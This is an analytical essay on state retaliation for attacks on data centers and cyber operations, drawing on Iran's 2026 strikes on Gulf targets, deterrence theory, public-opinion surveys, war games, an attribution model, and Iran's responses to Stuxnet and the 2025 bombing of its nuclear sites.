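Iran was fighting with damaged forces in both exchanges. By March 11 the United States and Israel had spent eleven days attacking Iran's missile launchers, radar sites and warships. No reliable public count exists of what survived, but the UAE's figures give a rough idea of how much Iran could still fire at one neighbor.

| Period | Ballistic missiles at the UAE | Drones at the UAE |
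|---|---|---|
| February 28 to March 14 | 294 (about 20 a day) | 1,600 (about 107 a day) |
| March 15 to March 31 | at least 106 (about 6 a day) | at least 300 (about 18 a day) |

The second row shows the end-of-March totals, more than 400 missiles and 1,900 drones, minus the mid-March totals. The two sets may not be fully comparable, since the mid-March totals cover weapons launched and the end-of-March totals cover weapons that air defenses engaged. Still, the daily rate seems to have fallen by around 70 percent for missiles and over 80 percent for drones. Bombing is the obvious explanation, although Iran may also have been saving weapons or sending them elsewhere.

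Iran's remaining forces could still do serious harm. They shot down an American F-15E fighter on April 3, and Iran says it took Amazon's Bahrain region offline that month. In July, Iran could still attack American forces in Jordan. Gulf News, citing a Wall Street Journal report on intercepted communications, says that Iran increased missile and drone production during the June truce. Hindustan Times' *Six months after first strikes, Iran hasn't lost* describes both sides as depleted by late August, but Iran as still able to hit the Gulf.

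Iran's choices therefore say more about retaliation by a weakened state than about what the United States or China would do.

### Matching, reach and pressure

In choosing its targets, Iran may have been matching the attack it had suffered, simply hitting what it could reach, or punishing the Gulf states for hosting American forces.

**Matching** best explains Iran's behavior in March. Iran had hit many civilian targets before March 11, but it declared banks to be military targets only after the attack on Bank Sepah, and a drone damaged a building in a banking district two days later. The attack seems to have changed at least what Iran said it would hit. The victim also has a lot of freedom to decide what counts as a match. The same building could be described as a bank, a data center or a military payroll office, and each description suggests a different target in return. Iran chose to call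 it a bank, which made Iran look most like an innocent victim and gave it a large set of poorly defended targets in Dubai.

Retaliation in kind is a much weaker explanation for Iran's July reprisal. A data center and an unfinished nuclear power plant are alike only in that both are civilian sites and sources of technological pride. If that were enough to count as a match, nearly any modern building would qualify.

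Darkhovin's counterpart was the UAE's Barakah nuclear power plant. Somebody had already hit an electrical generator outside Barakah's inner perimeter with a drone on May 17, starting a fire, according to the Arms Control Association's *Drone Strike on UAE Nuclear Plant Raises Concerns* (2026). But retaliation in kind would have been much harsher than the original attack, because Darkhovin held no nuclear material and Barakah was an operating plant. The IAEA's director, Rafael Grossi, told the Security Council in May that a hit on the power lines of an operating plant could make a reactor core more likely to melt, as Outlook India's *IAEA Investigating Reported Attack On Iran’s Darkhovin Nuclear Site* recounts. Iran's retaliation in another domain was therefore more restrained, and far less dangerous, than a strike on Barakah would have been.

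The limited range of Iran's drones explains why the targets were in the Gulf. Iran could not send drones to banks in New York or data centers in Virginia, so it attacked American companies and their hosts nearby. Range doesn't explain why Iran picked a data center. In the same days of July, Iran also claimed hits on radars, air defenses and a fighter jet, and Kuwait accused it of setting fire to power and desalination plants. All of these were within range, yet Iran chose to present its attack on Amazon as the retaliation for the strike on the Darkhovin nuclear site.

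Most of the attacks fit an attempt to put pressure on the countries that host American bases. On March 12, the day after the Bank Sepah statement, Iran's new supreme leader, Mojtaba Khamenei, urged neighboring countries to shut those bases, according to Xinhua's *Timeline* (2026). Iran could also keep damaging the Gulf's reputation for safety, as it had with the strikes on Amazon. Richard Nephew, a former US diplomat, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that businesses had always assumed the extra risk of operating in the Gulf was "essentially zero". A drone strike in the financial district undermines that assumption even if it damages only one building. Gulf News reports that Iran's plans in the summer included sabotaging undersea internet cables and stirring up unrest in Kuwait and Bahrain, though this rests on intelligence leaks that outsiders cannot check.

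The weakness of this explanation is that it would predict the same attacks without any trigger. Iran had been pressuring the Gulf states since the first day of the war, and it had hit Amazon in Bahrain before anyone bombed the bank or Darkhovin, so it is hard to believe the trigger had much influence in July. Iran appears to have chosen a target it already favored and cited a new grievance. In March, the bombing of the bank seems to have influenced Iran's threats and perhaps one attack, but Iran's reach and its aim of pressuring the Gulf states mostly explain the campaign.

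The Guards said what they were avenging on July 21, so American officials could not mistake the grievance. But the Guards made the message less clear by presenting other strikes in the same wave as a way to clear radars and air defenses out of the path of larger attacks. Cuarto Poder's *Continúan ataques de Irán a bases estadunidenses* reports that they separately told the enemy to prepare for still more powerful waves of missiles and drones. American officials therefore had little reason to think Iran believed its strike on Amazon had settled the attack on Darkhovin. The fighting paused in April and again in late June, both times because the two governments had agreed to stop all attacks.

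## Why retaliation often resembles the attack: theory, surveys and war games

When Iran claimed in July 2026 that it had destroyed an Amazon data center, it had to announce that this was revenge for the attack on the Darkhovin nuclear site, because nobody would have guessed it from the target. Ukraine's strike on Yandex's data center that October hardly needed explaining, because Russian forces had hit Ukrainian data centers about two weeks earlier. Ron Gurantz, a researcher at the US Army War College, bases a theory of retaliation on this difference.

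### A reprisal as a message

Gurantz (2024), in *Symbolic Communication and Cross-Domain Deterrence*, asks why threats of retaliation so often involve the same type of attack, and why threats to retaliate in another domain often lack credibility. He argues that retaliation in kind is essentially symbolic. It looks like the original attack, so the other side can tell what it is for.

According to this argument, a government that retaliates to prevent the next attack needs its opponent to understand that the reprisal punishes a particular act, is limited, and will stop if the provocations stop. Otherwise the opponent may mistake the reprisal for an opportunistic attack. It would then have no reason to change its behavior and might feel it has to hit back in self-defense.

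Retaliation that closely resembles the attack solves much of this problem. After North Korea launched eight missiles into the sea in 2022, South Korea and the United States fired eight missiles into the same waters. North Korea could hardly have thought the matching number was a coincidence.

A strike on an unrelated target doesn't resemble the original attack, so the opponent may not connect the two. A government that expects to be misunderstood has good reason not to carry out its threat, and the opponent can predict this. That is probably part of why threats to retaliate in another domain are less believable, although governments may also hesitate because the other domain is more dangerous.

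Retaliation may resemble the attack only in part. Gurantz's *Terrestrial Responses to Space Aggression*, an earlier article about attacks on satellites, describes the American response to an Iraqi plot to assassinate former President George H. W. Bush in 1993. The United States fired missiles at the Baghdad headquarters of the intelligence service behind the plot. Colin Powell, then America's most senior military officer, called the building the "closest thing to the provocation". Hitting it probably did little to stop Iraq from planning further operations.

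Retaliation can also resemble an attack without being proportionate to it. In August 1964 the United States bombed North Vietnamese naval vessels and coastal facilities after reports that torpedo boats had twice attacked American destroyers. The second attack almost certainly never happened. The bombing was out of proportion in several ways, including casualties, but it looked like an ordinary reprisal because the targets were naval.

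Gurantz acknowledges other reasons why a reprisal might resemble the attack. Self-defense often means hitting whatever the attack came from, military advisers tend to recommend what their own branch can do, and matching the size of an attack is easiest when the reprisal is identical. These reasons would produce retaliation in kind even if nobody cared about sending a message, so the best evidence for the theory comes from cases like the Baghdad strike, where the target had little military value. He chose his cases to illustrate the idea, and they don't show how often governments behave this way.

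*Cross-Domain Deterrence in American Foreign Policy* provides somewhat broader evidence by comparing crises including the Korean War, the Cuban missile crisis and the Stuxnet cyber attack on Iran. It found that the United States generally stayed in the domain where a crisis started and moved into others only later. This fits Gurantz's theory, but caution could also explain it, since American leaders tried to escalate in ways that would not provoke retaliation.

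### Making a different target count

Gurantz doubts that a president can make the purpose of a strike clear just by announcing it, because people interpret an action by how it looks. In February 2008, about a year after China destroyed one of its own satellites in a test, the United States also shot down one of its own. American officials said the satellite was out of control and dangerous, but Russia, China and many space experts took the shot as a response to China's test. By the same logic, if a state bombed a railroad bridge and called it retaliation for a lost satellite, the explanation would sound like an excuse.

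The alternative is to establish a connection before the crisis, so that the target seems fitting when the time comes. Gurantz suggests several ways to do this:

- A government can point to a shared function, for example by treating satellites and military communications on the ground as one kind of system.
- It can aim at other property of the organization responsible for the attack.
- It can popularize a new category. The term "weapons of mass destruction" taught people to think of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons together, although they work very differently.
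- It can hit the same type of target after every provocation until other states expect it.

None of these is easy. Gurantz thinks that setting a precedent would itself be an escalation and that rivals would never negotiate an agreement, so the remaining option is a long public campaign. The opponent can also pretend not to understand. Two thresholds would probably survive any campaign. One is killing people in response to an attack that killed nobody, which Gurantz considers the most important. The other is striking a state's own territory, though states cross that threshold fairly often.

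The theory applies fairly well to data centers. A power station that supplies an AI data center and a factory that makes AI chips are both obviously connected to it. A refinery or a port is not, so a government that wanted to strike one in reprisal would first have to establish a connection. The declared policy on American companies that the Center for Strategic and International Studies proposes would help to do this in advance. Iran instead improvised a connection when it called the Bank Sepah building a bank and threatened other banks.

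A bigger difference is that data centers, unlike satellites, stand on a state's soil, so the attacker has usually crossed the territorial threshold already. Responding with a missile strike on a data center in the attacker's country would not cross a new territorial threshold. But an attack on a nearly empty server building may kill nobody, and a reprisal that killed dozens would look like escalation even if it destroyed much less computing power.

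### Where an exchange could stop

A recognizable reprisal doesn't necessarily end the fighting. Russia understood Ukraine's strikes on its data centers, but the exchange went on. Thomas Schelling's earlier work deals with how enemies who can't negotiate might still settle on a limit.

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two had not agreed on a time or place. Many chose Grand Central Station at noon because they expected the other person to think of it too, even though it wasn't the best place to meet. Schelling argued that limits in war work similarly. A river, a border or the complete non-use of nuclear weapons can serve as a stopping point because each side notices it and knows the other does too. A limit of twelve nuclear weapons would be much weaker, since nothing distinguishes twelve from thirteen.

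The Korean War had limits of this sort. Gurantz notes that the United States did not use nuclear weapons, bomb Chinese territory or launch attacks at sea, partly because it feared the same kinds of attack in return.

After a compute strike, the most conspicuous limits would be "data centers only" and "one for one". A limit based on equal losses of computing power would be hard to keep, because neither side could see how much the other had lost, and each would have a reason to exaggerate its losses. "One for one" could also be hard to keep, because data centers vary enormously in size. If the attacker destroyed the victim's largest site and the victim could only reach a small one, the victim might well want to hit several.

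A limit, or threshold, also becomes stronger the longer states respect it. In *Thresholds in Cyberspace* (2019), Jacquelyn Schneider, a political scientist at Stanford's Hoover Institution, lists such a record of restraint among the things that make a threshold strong, along with agreed definitions and attacks that happen in the open. She distinguishes thresholds based on the means of attack, such as the ban on chemical weapons, from those based on its effects, such as harm to civilians. States have almost no record of restraint on attacks against data centers, and no governments have agreed on how to define such attacks.

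She also describes an American dilemma. The United States wants other states to tolerate its low-level cyber operations without responding violently, but to expect severe punishment if they launch a major cyber attack on the United States. This requires two thresholds, and rivals have to be able to tell which one an operation has crossed.

### The weapon or the damage

If a government judged an attack by its damage alone, it could answer a cyber attack with bombs whenever the losses were as large as those from a bombing. Farrell and Glaser (2018) discuss this approach and the worry that people may see a line between cyber and physical attacks, so the other side could treat a physical response to a cyber attack as a dangerous escalation whatever the losses.

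Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Schneider tested whether the American public sees such a line. In an article on the political science site Good Authority, they describe an experiment with almost 1,100 US citizens recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labor market. Each respondent read about one attack on critical American infrastructure, then said what retaliation they would support. According to Schneider's slides in *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence*, the target was a power plant, and nine versions of the story varied the means of attack (cyber, conventional or nuclear) and the result (economic damage, loss of life or nuclear fallout).

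When the attack killed thousands of Americans, support for retaliatory airstrikes was:

| Means of attack | Support for airstrikes |
|---|---|
| Cyber | 42 percent |
| Conventional | 55 percent |
| Nuclear | 62 percent |

The deaths were the same in each version, so the means of attack mattered to respondents. Kreps and Schneider also concluded that Americans would see a nuclear response to a cyber attack as excessive and would not support it.

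If the researchers divided respondents evenly, only about 120 people read each version, so each percentage has a margin of error of about nine points. The 13-point gap between cyber and conventional attack is then just large enough that it is unlikely to be due to chance, while the 7-point gap between conventional and nuclear attack could easily be noise. The finding about cyber attacks is more secure than it would be from these three percentages alone, because Kreps and Schneider report weaker support for retaliation against cyber attacks across the experiment.

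Researchers offer several possible explanations. Nobody had died in a cyber attack, so respondents may have struggled to imagine thousands of deaths from one. People may doubt that investigators can identify the attacker. Deaths from a failed power grid or water supply would come days later, without explosions. *Responding to Uncertainty*, which reviews this research, says that the reason remains unclear and that people's psychological responses to cyber and conventional terrorism are similar.

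Public support for retaliation also depends on the damage an attack does. For *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation* (2021), Shandler, Gross and colleagues showed 2,028 people in three countries television news reports of cyber and conventional terror attacks. According to *Responding to Uncertainty*, this study and an earlier one by Kreps and Debak Das found support for retaliation when a cyber attack caused casualties, while other researchers found that people preferred restraint after election interference.

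A strike on an AI data center may kill no one, so the most useful result here concerns economic damage. The World's *Ladder Theory Part II* (2022), a newsletter produced by Inkstick Media, describes an experiment by Leal and Musgrave that found no clear line between severe and less severe cyber attacks. By the newsletter's account, billions of dollars in economic damage drew the same retaliation as several deaths, and the type of target mattered less. A large AI data center costs billions of dollars, so if the result holds, destroying one without killing anyone could anger the public about as much as an attack that killed several people.

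No published experiment seems to have tested how people think their government should respond to an attack on a data center. The nearest recent work is the University of Virginia's *Data Center Opinion Monitor*, a 2026 survey of more than 3,200 American adults with a built-in experiment. It measured opposition to new data centers and tested which investments people would want from technology companies in return. It found that support was scarce and costly to win. Whether people who oppose a local data center would also be indifferent to a foreign attack on one is unknown. They might not be, since a foreign attack, unlike a planning dispute, raises questions of national pride and safety.

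### War games and the cyber record

War games, in which people take on a role and respond to events, have mostly produced results similar to those of the surveys. Kreps and Schneider report that, in crisis war games, American decision-makers were more likely to ignore cyber attacks of any level than to respond with military force. The Monkey Cage's *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (2018) describes games in which players acting as the Chinese leadership tended to wait, gather intelligence and lobby diplomatically. The researchers then presented a similar crisis to 800 survey respondents. About 52 percent chose to de-escalate, 30 percent chose minor diplomatic or economic escalation and 18 percent preferred offensive escalation.

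In *What do we know about cyber escalation?*, Jensen and Valeriano (2019) conclude from simulations and surveys that cyber operations offer leaders a way out of a crisis by letting them respond without military force.

The same mildness makes cyber attacks a poor way to send a message. Summarizing the war games, Schneider found no evidence that cyber operations work as signals. Players had trouble connecting an operation with its effect, partly for technical reasons and partly because people don't naturally link the two. Cyber operations also suffered from what game theorists call the "cheap talk" problem, in which a signal that requires little sacrifice is weak evidence of the sender's resolve. If a government answered a missile strike on its data centers with malware, the attacker might therefore not notice, or might not see it as a sign of resolve.

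The record of real cyber attacks is also reassuring. *Cyber Operations as Imperfect Tools of Escalation* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2019) cites a survey of incidents between rival states from 2000 to 2014, which found that most responses were mild and close in severity to the original incident. Borghard and Lonergan found only two cases of a state answering cyber operations with physical force: American drone strikes against the Islamic State in 2015 and the Israeli air strike on Hamas hackers in 2019. Both targets were armed groups with little ability to escalate in return.

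Borghard and Lonergan give four reasons why cyber attacks rarely lead to something worse.

**The victim may have no cyber response ready.** Hackers can take a long time to find a way into the specific system they want to damage, and a software update can then close it off. General Paul Nakasone, then head of US Cyber Command, said in 2019 that its cyber tools rarely lasted six months, whereas a guided bomb can sit in storage for a decade.

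**Cyber attacks usually have limited effects.** Borghard and Lonergan compare a large cyber attack on the power grid with Hurricane Sandy, which cut power to more than 8.5 million people in 2012. The hurricane killed 159 people in the United States, about 50 of them because of long power cuts. Even modest bombing can do far more harm. NotPetya, the most expensive cyber attack when they wrote, cost an estimated $10 billion in 2017, but no victim treated it as an act of war.

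Using a cyber weapon often reveals how the attackers got in, so they may lose both the weapon and a valuable source of intelligence.

**Losses from cyber attacks rarely seem to justify bombing.** The attacks had not caused the visible violence that makes a public demand revenge, so leaders faced little pressure to respond with physical force.

These reasons depend on what cyber attacks have done so far. Borghard and Lonergan themselves see the greatest danger when the stakes are high and one side wants to escalate but lacks a suitable cyber weapon, and so may turn to physical force. A government that had just lost a training run it considered vital might fit that description. Without malware ready to strike back in kind, it would be more likely either to bomb or to do nothing violent.

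Crises may also change how people behave. Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, argue that cyber operations relieve pressure in calm times but can destabilize an acute crisis. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* notes that nuclear-armed states of similar strength have never used cyber operations against each other in such a crisis. The evidence of restraint therefore comes mostly from peacetime hacking, which is a poor guide to how a state would respond to a strike on a leading AI data center.

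In *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer used a war game with 580 players to study nuclear escalation. Players who feared that their nuclear forces were vulnerable to hacking did not rush to use them first, but players with a cyber weapon became overconfident and attacked the other side's forces more aggressively, which was the greater danger. In an interview for Texas National Security Review's *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability* (2026), Schneider distinguished deliberate escalation from inadvertent escalation and from the accidental use of nuclear weapons. Asking people in a survey which response they prefer can only provide evidence about deliberate escalation.

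### When the victim is unsure who attacked

Governments often take time to identify a hacker, and sometimes they get it wrong. When hackers broke into American military networks through Abu Dhabi in 1998, investigators first blamed Iraq. The United States sent a team to Abu Dhabi, which found a room full of servers. The hackers turned out to be two sixteen-year-olds in San Francisco and an eighteen-year-old Israeli.

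*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2019) uses this incident to introduce a mathematical model of how doubt about who attacked affects deterrence. The model has several possible attackers and one defender. An attacker gains *x* from attacking and loses 1 if the defender retaliates against it. The defender gets *y* from retaliating against the guilty state and *y* − 1 from retaliating against an innocent one, which is a loss when *y* is below 1.

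Let *p* be the defender's confidence that it has the right state. Its expected payoff from retaliating is then

*p* × *y* + (1 − *p*) × (*y* − 1) = *y* − (1 − *p*).

The term 1 − *p* is the defender's remaining doubt, so the defender should retaliate only if *y* is larger than that doubt. If *y* is 0.3, the defender needs to be more than 70 percent sure.

The attacker doesn't know exactly how much the defender wants revenge. Suppose it thinks *y* is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The chance of retaliation then equals *p*. Suppose also that destroying a data center is worth 0.7 to the attacker. The table gives the results for three levels of confidence.

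| Defender's confidence | Defender's expected payoff from retaliating, if *y* is 0.3 | Chance of retaliation, as the attacker sees it | Attacker's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 percent | 0.3 | 100 percent | −0.3 |
| 90 percent | 0.2 | 90 percent | −0.2 |
| 60 percent | −0.1 | 60 percent | 0.1 |

The attack is not worth it if the attacker is 90 percent confident that it will be punished, but it is worth it at 60 percent, even if the data center's value to the attacker and the severity of the punishment stay the same.

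Confidence is fixed in these numbers, but in the full model it also depends on how the other suspects behave. If two states are equally suspected, each faces a 50 percent chance of retaliation after an attack that leaves no clues. If one of them becomes three times as likely to attack as the other, suspicion shifts to 75 percent and 25 percent. The less aggressive state now faces half the risk and may decide to attack too. Baliga and colleagues describe this as hiding behind a more aggressive state, and give the example of Russian military hackers who attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics through North Korean internet addresses.

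In the model, better evidence usually strengthens deterrence, but there are exceptions. A defender that needs to be 70 percent sure who attacked before it retaliates might already be 75 percent sure and still investigate further. The investigation is equally likely to raise its confidence to 95 percent or lower it to 55 percent. The defender now retaliates only if its confidence rises, so a guilty attacker escapes more than a third of the time. Baliga and colleagues conclude that pursuing too much certainty is often a mistake.

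In the model, adding a more destructive way to retaliate always helps the defender, but adding a less destructive one can weaken deterrence. A mild cyber option might do so if attackers expected the victim to choose it over a missile strike. The model leaves out counter-retaliation, so it can't show whether the more destructive weapon would lead to a longer war.

Doubt about who carried out an attack can have political as well as technical causes. Kreps and Das, in *Warring from the virtual to the real*, found that Americans were more supportive of retaliation for a cyber attack when both parties agreed on who had carried it out. An attacker might therefore benefit from a partisan argument over the evidence even if the intelligence agencies had no doubts.

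### Voters, players and leaders

Surveys of the public matter here only if leaders pay attention to public opinion, and there is some evidence that they do. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a study of nuclear threats, cites an experiment by Tomz, Weeks and Yarhi-Milo on members of Israel's parliament. The members were more willing to use military force when they learned that the public favored it, because they feared the political consequences of defying voters.

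That supports using surveys to estimate the pressure on a democratic government. It is much weaker evidence about China or Russia, where leaders have other ways to manage opinion. Even in a democracy, a president can change what the public wants by describing an attack as an outrage or as an accident, and can keep some attacks secret.

*Wargames as Data* (2023) warns that people tend to answer surveys according to their ideals and may act differently in practice. Surveys also can't easily include an opponent who responds. Someone who supports an airstrike in a questionnaire doesn't have to consider what the other side will do the next day, which is most of what a leader would worry about when facing a state with intact nuclear forces.

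War games include an opponent, but players know that nobody will die. They might be more reckless than real leaders because they have nothing to lose, or more restrained because they feel no grief or anger. The people playing China's leaders also have to guess what those leaders value. It is reasonable to trust the games more when experienced officials played and when several groups behaved alike, but even then they are more useful for finding options and misunderstandings than for predicting how likely a response is.

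### The same loss by malware and by missile

Suppose a company loses $2 billion in one of two ways. Either malware quietly corrupts a training run, the long computation that produces an AI model, and ruins months of work, or a missile destroys a data center at night and kills nobody. Most of the evidence suggests the government would respond more harshly to the missile.

The public would see a burning building on the news but would not see a ruined training run. The government would probably know within hours where the missile came from, but the malware might pass for a software fault for weeks, and the government could keep it secret to avoid pressure to respond. In the attribution model's table, the missile belongs near the top row and the malware could easily belong at the bottom. The missile has also crossed a border, so firing one back would look like a response in kind. MAIM relies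 partly on this difference, since its proposed escalation ladder puts covert sabotage well below bombing.

The survey evidence for such a gap is indirect. Kreps and Schneider's 13-point difference comes from attacks that killed thousands of people, and nobody knows whether it would be larger or smaller if an attack killed no one. The two attacks could also harm the company unequally even if the damage costs the same. After the malware attack, the company still has its chips and can restart from an earlier saved copy of the model, if it has a clean one, while after the missile strike it may have to wait a year or more for new chips and a new building.

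A government that cared mainly about a race with a rival might measure the loss in months instead of dollars. If the malware delayed it by six months when it believed six months would decide the race, it would have little reason to retaliate less harshly just because the weapon was software. It would still need to identify the attacker and find a reprisal that the attacker would connect with a failure nobody else had seen.

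## Iran's answers to attacks on its nuclear program in 2010 and 2025

Iran's nuclear program has been attacked with both malware and bombs. Around 2009 and 2010, a computer worm called Stuxnet, which most accounts attribute to the United States and Israel, apparently broke centrifuges at Iran's main uranium enrichment plant. In June 2025, American forces bombed that plant and two other nuclear sites. Iran was still able to retaliate after both attacks. It probably responded to Stuxnet about two years later, with cyber attacks on banks, and it responded to the bombing within two days, with a missile attack that it had announced in advance.

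### The broken centrifuges at Natanz

Centrifuges spin uranium gas at very high speed to concentrate the form of uranium that reactors and bombs need. In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran removed and replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at its Natanz plant, more than a tenth of the peak number installed. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, worked this out from UN inspectors' reports. Iran's centrifuges normally broke at rates of up to 10 percent a year, but this was a lot of breakage in a few months.

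Stuxnet is a good explanation for the centrifuge failures at Natanz. The worm was designed to take over control equipment, change the speed of the motors and switch off the warnings, so that operators would see nothing wrong. The speeds in its code closely fit Iran's centrifuges. Albright and colleagues were still cautious, because they could not confirm that Natanz used the exact equipment the worm targeted, and badly made parts might have caused some of the failures.

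The setback was modest even if the worm caused all of it. Iran's production of enriched uranium rose during the same months. In a February 2011 update reported by Dawn, Albright and colleagues concluded that the attack had slowed the plant's expansion without delaying the build-up of uranium.

They also thought the Iranians probably did not know what was breaking their machines. A security company identified the worm in mid-June 2010, according to Encyclopedia.pub. CBS News' *Iran Confirms Stuxnet Worm Halted Centrifuges* reports that Iran at first denied the worm had done any damage. On November 23 the head of its atomic energy organization said that "Westerners" had sent a virus more than a year earlier, but that his staff had caught it in time. Six days later President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted that software had caused problems for "a limited number" of centrifuges.

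Most of a year passed between the breakages and the admission. Ignorance probably explains part of the delay, but Iran also had reasons to keep quiet once it knew. A government that says it has lost little is under less pressure to retaliate. For the time being, Iran accepted the loss, replaced the machines and went on enriching uranium.

### The attacks on American banks and Saudi Aramco

The order of events matters for judging what Iran was retaliating for.

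| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 2009 to early 2010 | About 1,000 centrifuges fail at Natanz |
| June 2010 | A security company identifies the worm |
| November 2010 | Iran admits that software damaged centrifuges |
| December 2011 | Attacks on American banks' websites begin |
| April 2012 | A cyber attack hits Iran's oil industry |
| June 2012 | The New York Times reports that President Obama ordered cyber attacks on Iran's enrichment plants |
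| August 2012 | Malware wipes computers at Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company |
| September 2012 | The attacks on banks become almost weekly |

The attackers flooded the banks' websites with traffic until customers could not log in. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Charges Against Seven Iranians*, they hit 46 companies on more than 176 days and cost the banks tens of millions of dollars, but did not steal customers' data. The seven Iranians charged worked for two companies that the Revolutionary Guards allegedly sponsored. Prosecutors announced the charges in March 2016 and did not give a motive.

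The best evidence of a motive is a secret April 2013 document from the U.S. National Security Agency (NSA). Edward Snowden leaked it, and The Intercept's *NSA Claims Iran Learned from Western Cyberattacks* (2015) describes it. NSA analysts wrote that, according to intercepted communications, the bank attacks were "in retaliation to Western activities against Iran's nuclear sector" and senior Iranian officials knew about them. This is fairly strong evidence because the analysts were briefing their own director, not trying to persuade the public.

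The NSA's wording is weaker evidence about Stuxnet in particular. The analysts did not name the worm in their two paragraphs on Iranian cyber attacks, which Meister reprints in *Wie man in den Wald ruft*. The phrase "Western activities" might also cover other operations, such as a second virus called Flame. Stuxnet is the most likely trigger because it had done the most visible damage, but the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Cyber Competition Between the United States and Iran* is more specific than the NSA when it presents the bank attacks as an answer to Stuxnet.

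The connection between Stuxnet and the Aramco attack is much weaker. The Aramco attack wiped data from about 35,000 of the company's computers. According to emptywheel (2015), early suspects included activists, a lone hacker and Aramco insiders, and people did not generally describe the attack as Iran's revenge for Stuxnet until later. The NSA analysts instead mentioned it together with the "similar cyber attack" on Iran's oil industry four months earlier, in April. The April attack is a better candidate for the trigger because it was more recent, hit the same industry and used malware known as Wiper. However, the analysts cited it as something Iran had learned from and did not say that Iran was avenging it. Saudi Arabia's oil company would also be an odd target for revenge unless Iran blamed the Saudis or could not reach anyone else.

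If the bank attacks were a reply to Stuxnet, they matched it only in part. Iran answered one cyber attack with another, so it stayed in the same domain, but a bank's website is a very different target from an enrichment plant. The bank attacks were also far milder. The Council on Foreign Relations interprets Iran's cyber attacks in these years as calibrated to respond in kind and show commitment without escalating. The Aramco attack, if it was Iran's, supports this. By August 2012 Iran could destroy data on thousands of computers, yet it spent the following months merely blocking American bank websites. (The banks may also have been harder to break into.)

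The bank attacks were a poor message, however. American officials knew their purpose because the NSA was listening to Iranian communications, but nobody looking at a frozen JPMorgan Chase website would have thought of Natanz. Gurantz's theory predicts this problem for a reprisal that doesn't resemble the attack it answers.

The exchange nonetheless stayed limited. The indictment was a mild public response that came almost three years after the attacks ended, and the two governments went on negotiating about the nuclear program. Borghard and Lonergan argue that cyber operations take long enough to prepare that tempers cool in the meantime, which may have helped. Iran could not simply send Stuxnet back, because the worm's makers had tailored it to a particular model of industrial controller. It spread to computers around the world but destroyed equipment only at Natanz.

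### The bombing of June 2025 and the attack on Al Udeid

On June 22, 2025, nine days into an Israeli air campaign against Iran, seven American B-2 bombers dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs on Natanz and on Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain. Cruise missiles hit a third site at Isfahan, where Iran converted uranium into gas for the centrifuges. Twelve of the bombs went into two ventilation shafts at Fordow, as General Dan Caine, the most senior American officer, explained in his *Second Press Briefing on Operation Midnight Hammer* (2025).

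Rafael Grossi of the International Atomic Energy Agency expected "very significant damage" at Fordow because centrifuges are so sensitive to vibration. He also reported damage to buildings and tunnel entrances at Isfahan. But Iran may have moved some nuclear material before the strikes, according to *Iran Update Special Report, June 23, 2025, Evening Edition* (Parry, Reddy and colleagues, 2025). Iran had therefore lost centrifuges, but not necessarily all the material they had produced.

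Iran could not strike American nuclear plants in return, because they were out of range of its missiles and it had no bombers that could reach them. Israel's reactor near Dimona was within range, but a strike on it might have spread radiation and would not have harmed the United States. Iran could, however, reach American bases in the Gulf.

Iran chose Al Udeid in Qatar, the largest American base in the Middle East, as its target. It warned the United States through two diplomatic channels hours before the attack and also warned Qatar, according to a Reuters source cited by The Jerusalem Post. By the evening of June 23, Caine said, only about 44 American soldiers remained on the base, to operate two Patriot missile batteries. The base was so empty partly because of the warning, but satellite images showed that unsheltered aircraft had already left by June 17, before the United States had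 bombed anything.

President Trump said that Iran fired 14 missiles, and that defenders shot down 13 and let the last one go because it posed no threat. According to Binnie, in *Qatari, US air defences defeat Iranian ballistic missile attack*, a Qatari general counted 19 missiles and said that one landed inside the base. That missile hit a dome that housed a $15 million satellite communications terminal. The Pentagon acknowledged the hit on July 11, hours after Gambrell (2025), in *Pentagon acknowledges Iran's attack on Qatar air base hit dome*, published satellite images showing that the dome was gone. Nobody was killed or hurt.

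Iran's Supreme National Security Council said it had fired as many missiles as the United States had dropped bombs. Trump called the attack a "very weak response" and thanked Iran for the "early notice". About five hours after the attack, he announced a ceasefire between Iran and Israel.

### What the number and the warning did

The number of missiles Iran claimed to have fired matched the American strike only because Iran counted the bombs dropped on Fordow and Natanz and left out the cruise missiles that hit Isfahan, as Rudaw's account of the operation shows. If Qatar's figure is right, Iran also fired five more missiles than it claimed. The American strike did far more damage, wrecking much of Iran's enrichment program, while Iran's missiles destroyed a dome.

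But the number did give Iran a place to stop. The American defense secretary had said that fourteen bombs were dropped, so fourteen was not the kind of arbitrary limit that Schelling thought weak. Once Iran had said that its missiles matched the bombs in number, it could tell its own public that it had repaid the attack in full, and a second salvo would have contradicted that. Trump had no reason to dispute the figure, and he used it himself.

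The number of missiles mattered less for explaining the attack's purpose, which was already clear enough because Iran aimed them at an American base a day after American bombers had hit Iran.

The warning kept Iran below a threshold the United States had declared. Trump had said he would respond if Iran harmed American personnel, and Iran gave them time to leave. Iran also said it had picked Al Udeid because it was outside populated areas, according to Fortune (2025). A similar exchange took place in January 2020, after the United States killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani. Iran gave warning before firing between 15 and 22 missiles at two sites in Iraq, and Trump did not retaliate.

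These limits gave Iran's military answer some of the advantages of retaliation in kind, because the Americans could tell what it was for, that it was limited in size and that it was over. But it did not inflict a comparable loss, which is the other main feature of retaliation in kind.

A warning can also fail to protect people. The 2020 attack injured at least 64 American service members, although they had time to reach bunkers. In 2025 a missile reached a base where American soldiers were operating the air defenses. If it had killed several of them, the matching number of missiles would probably have mattered very little.

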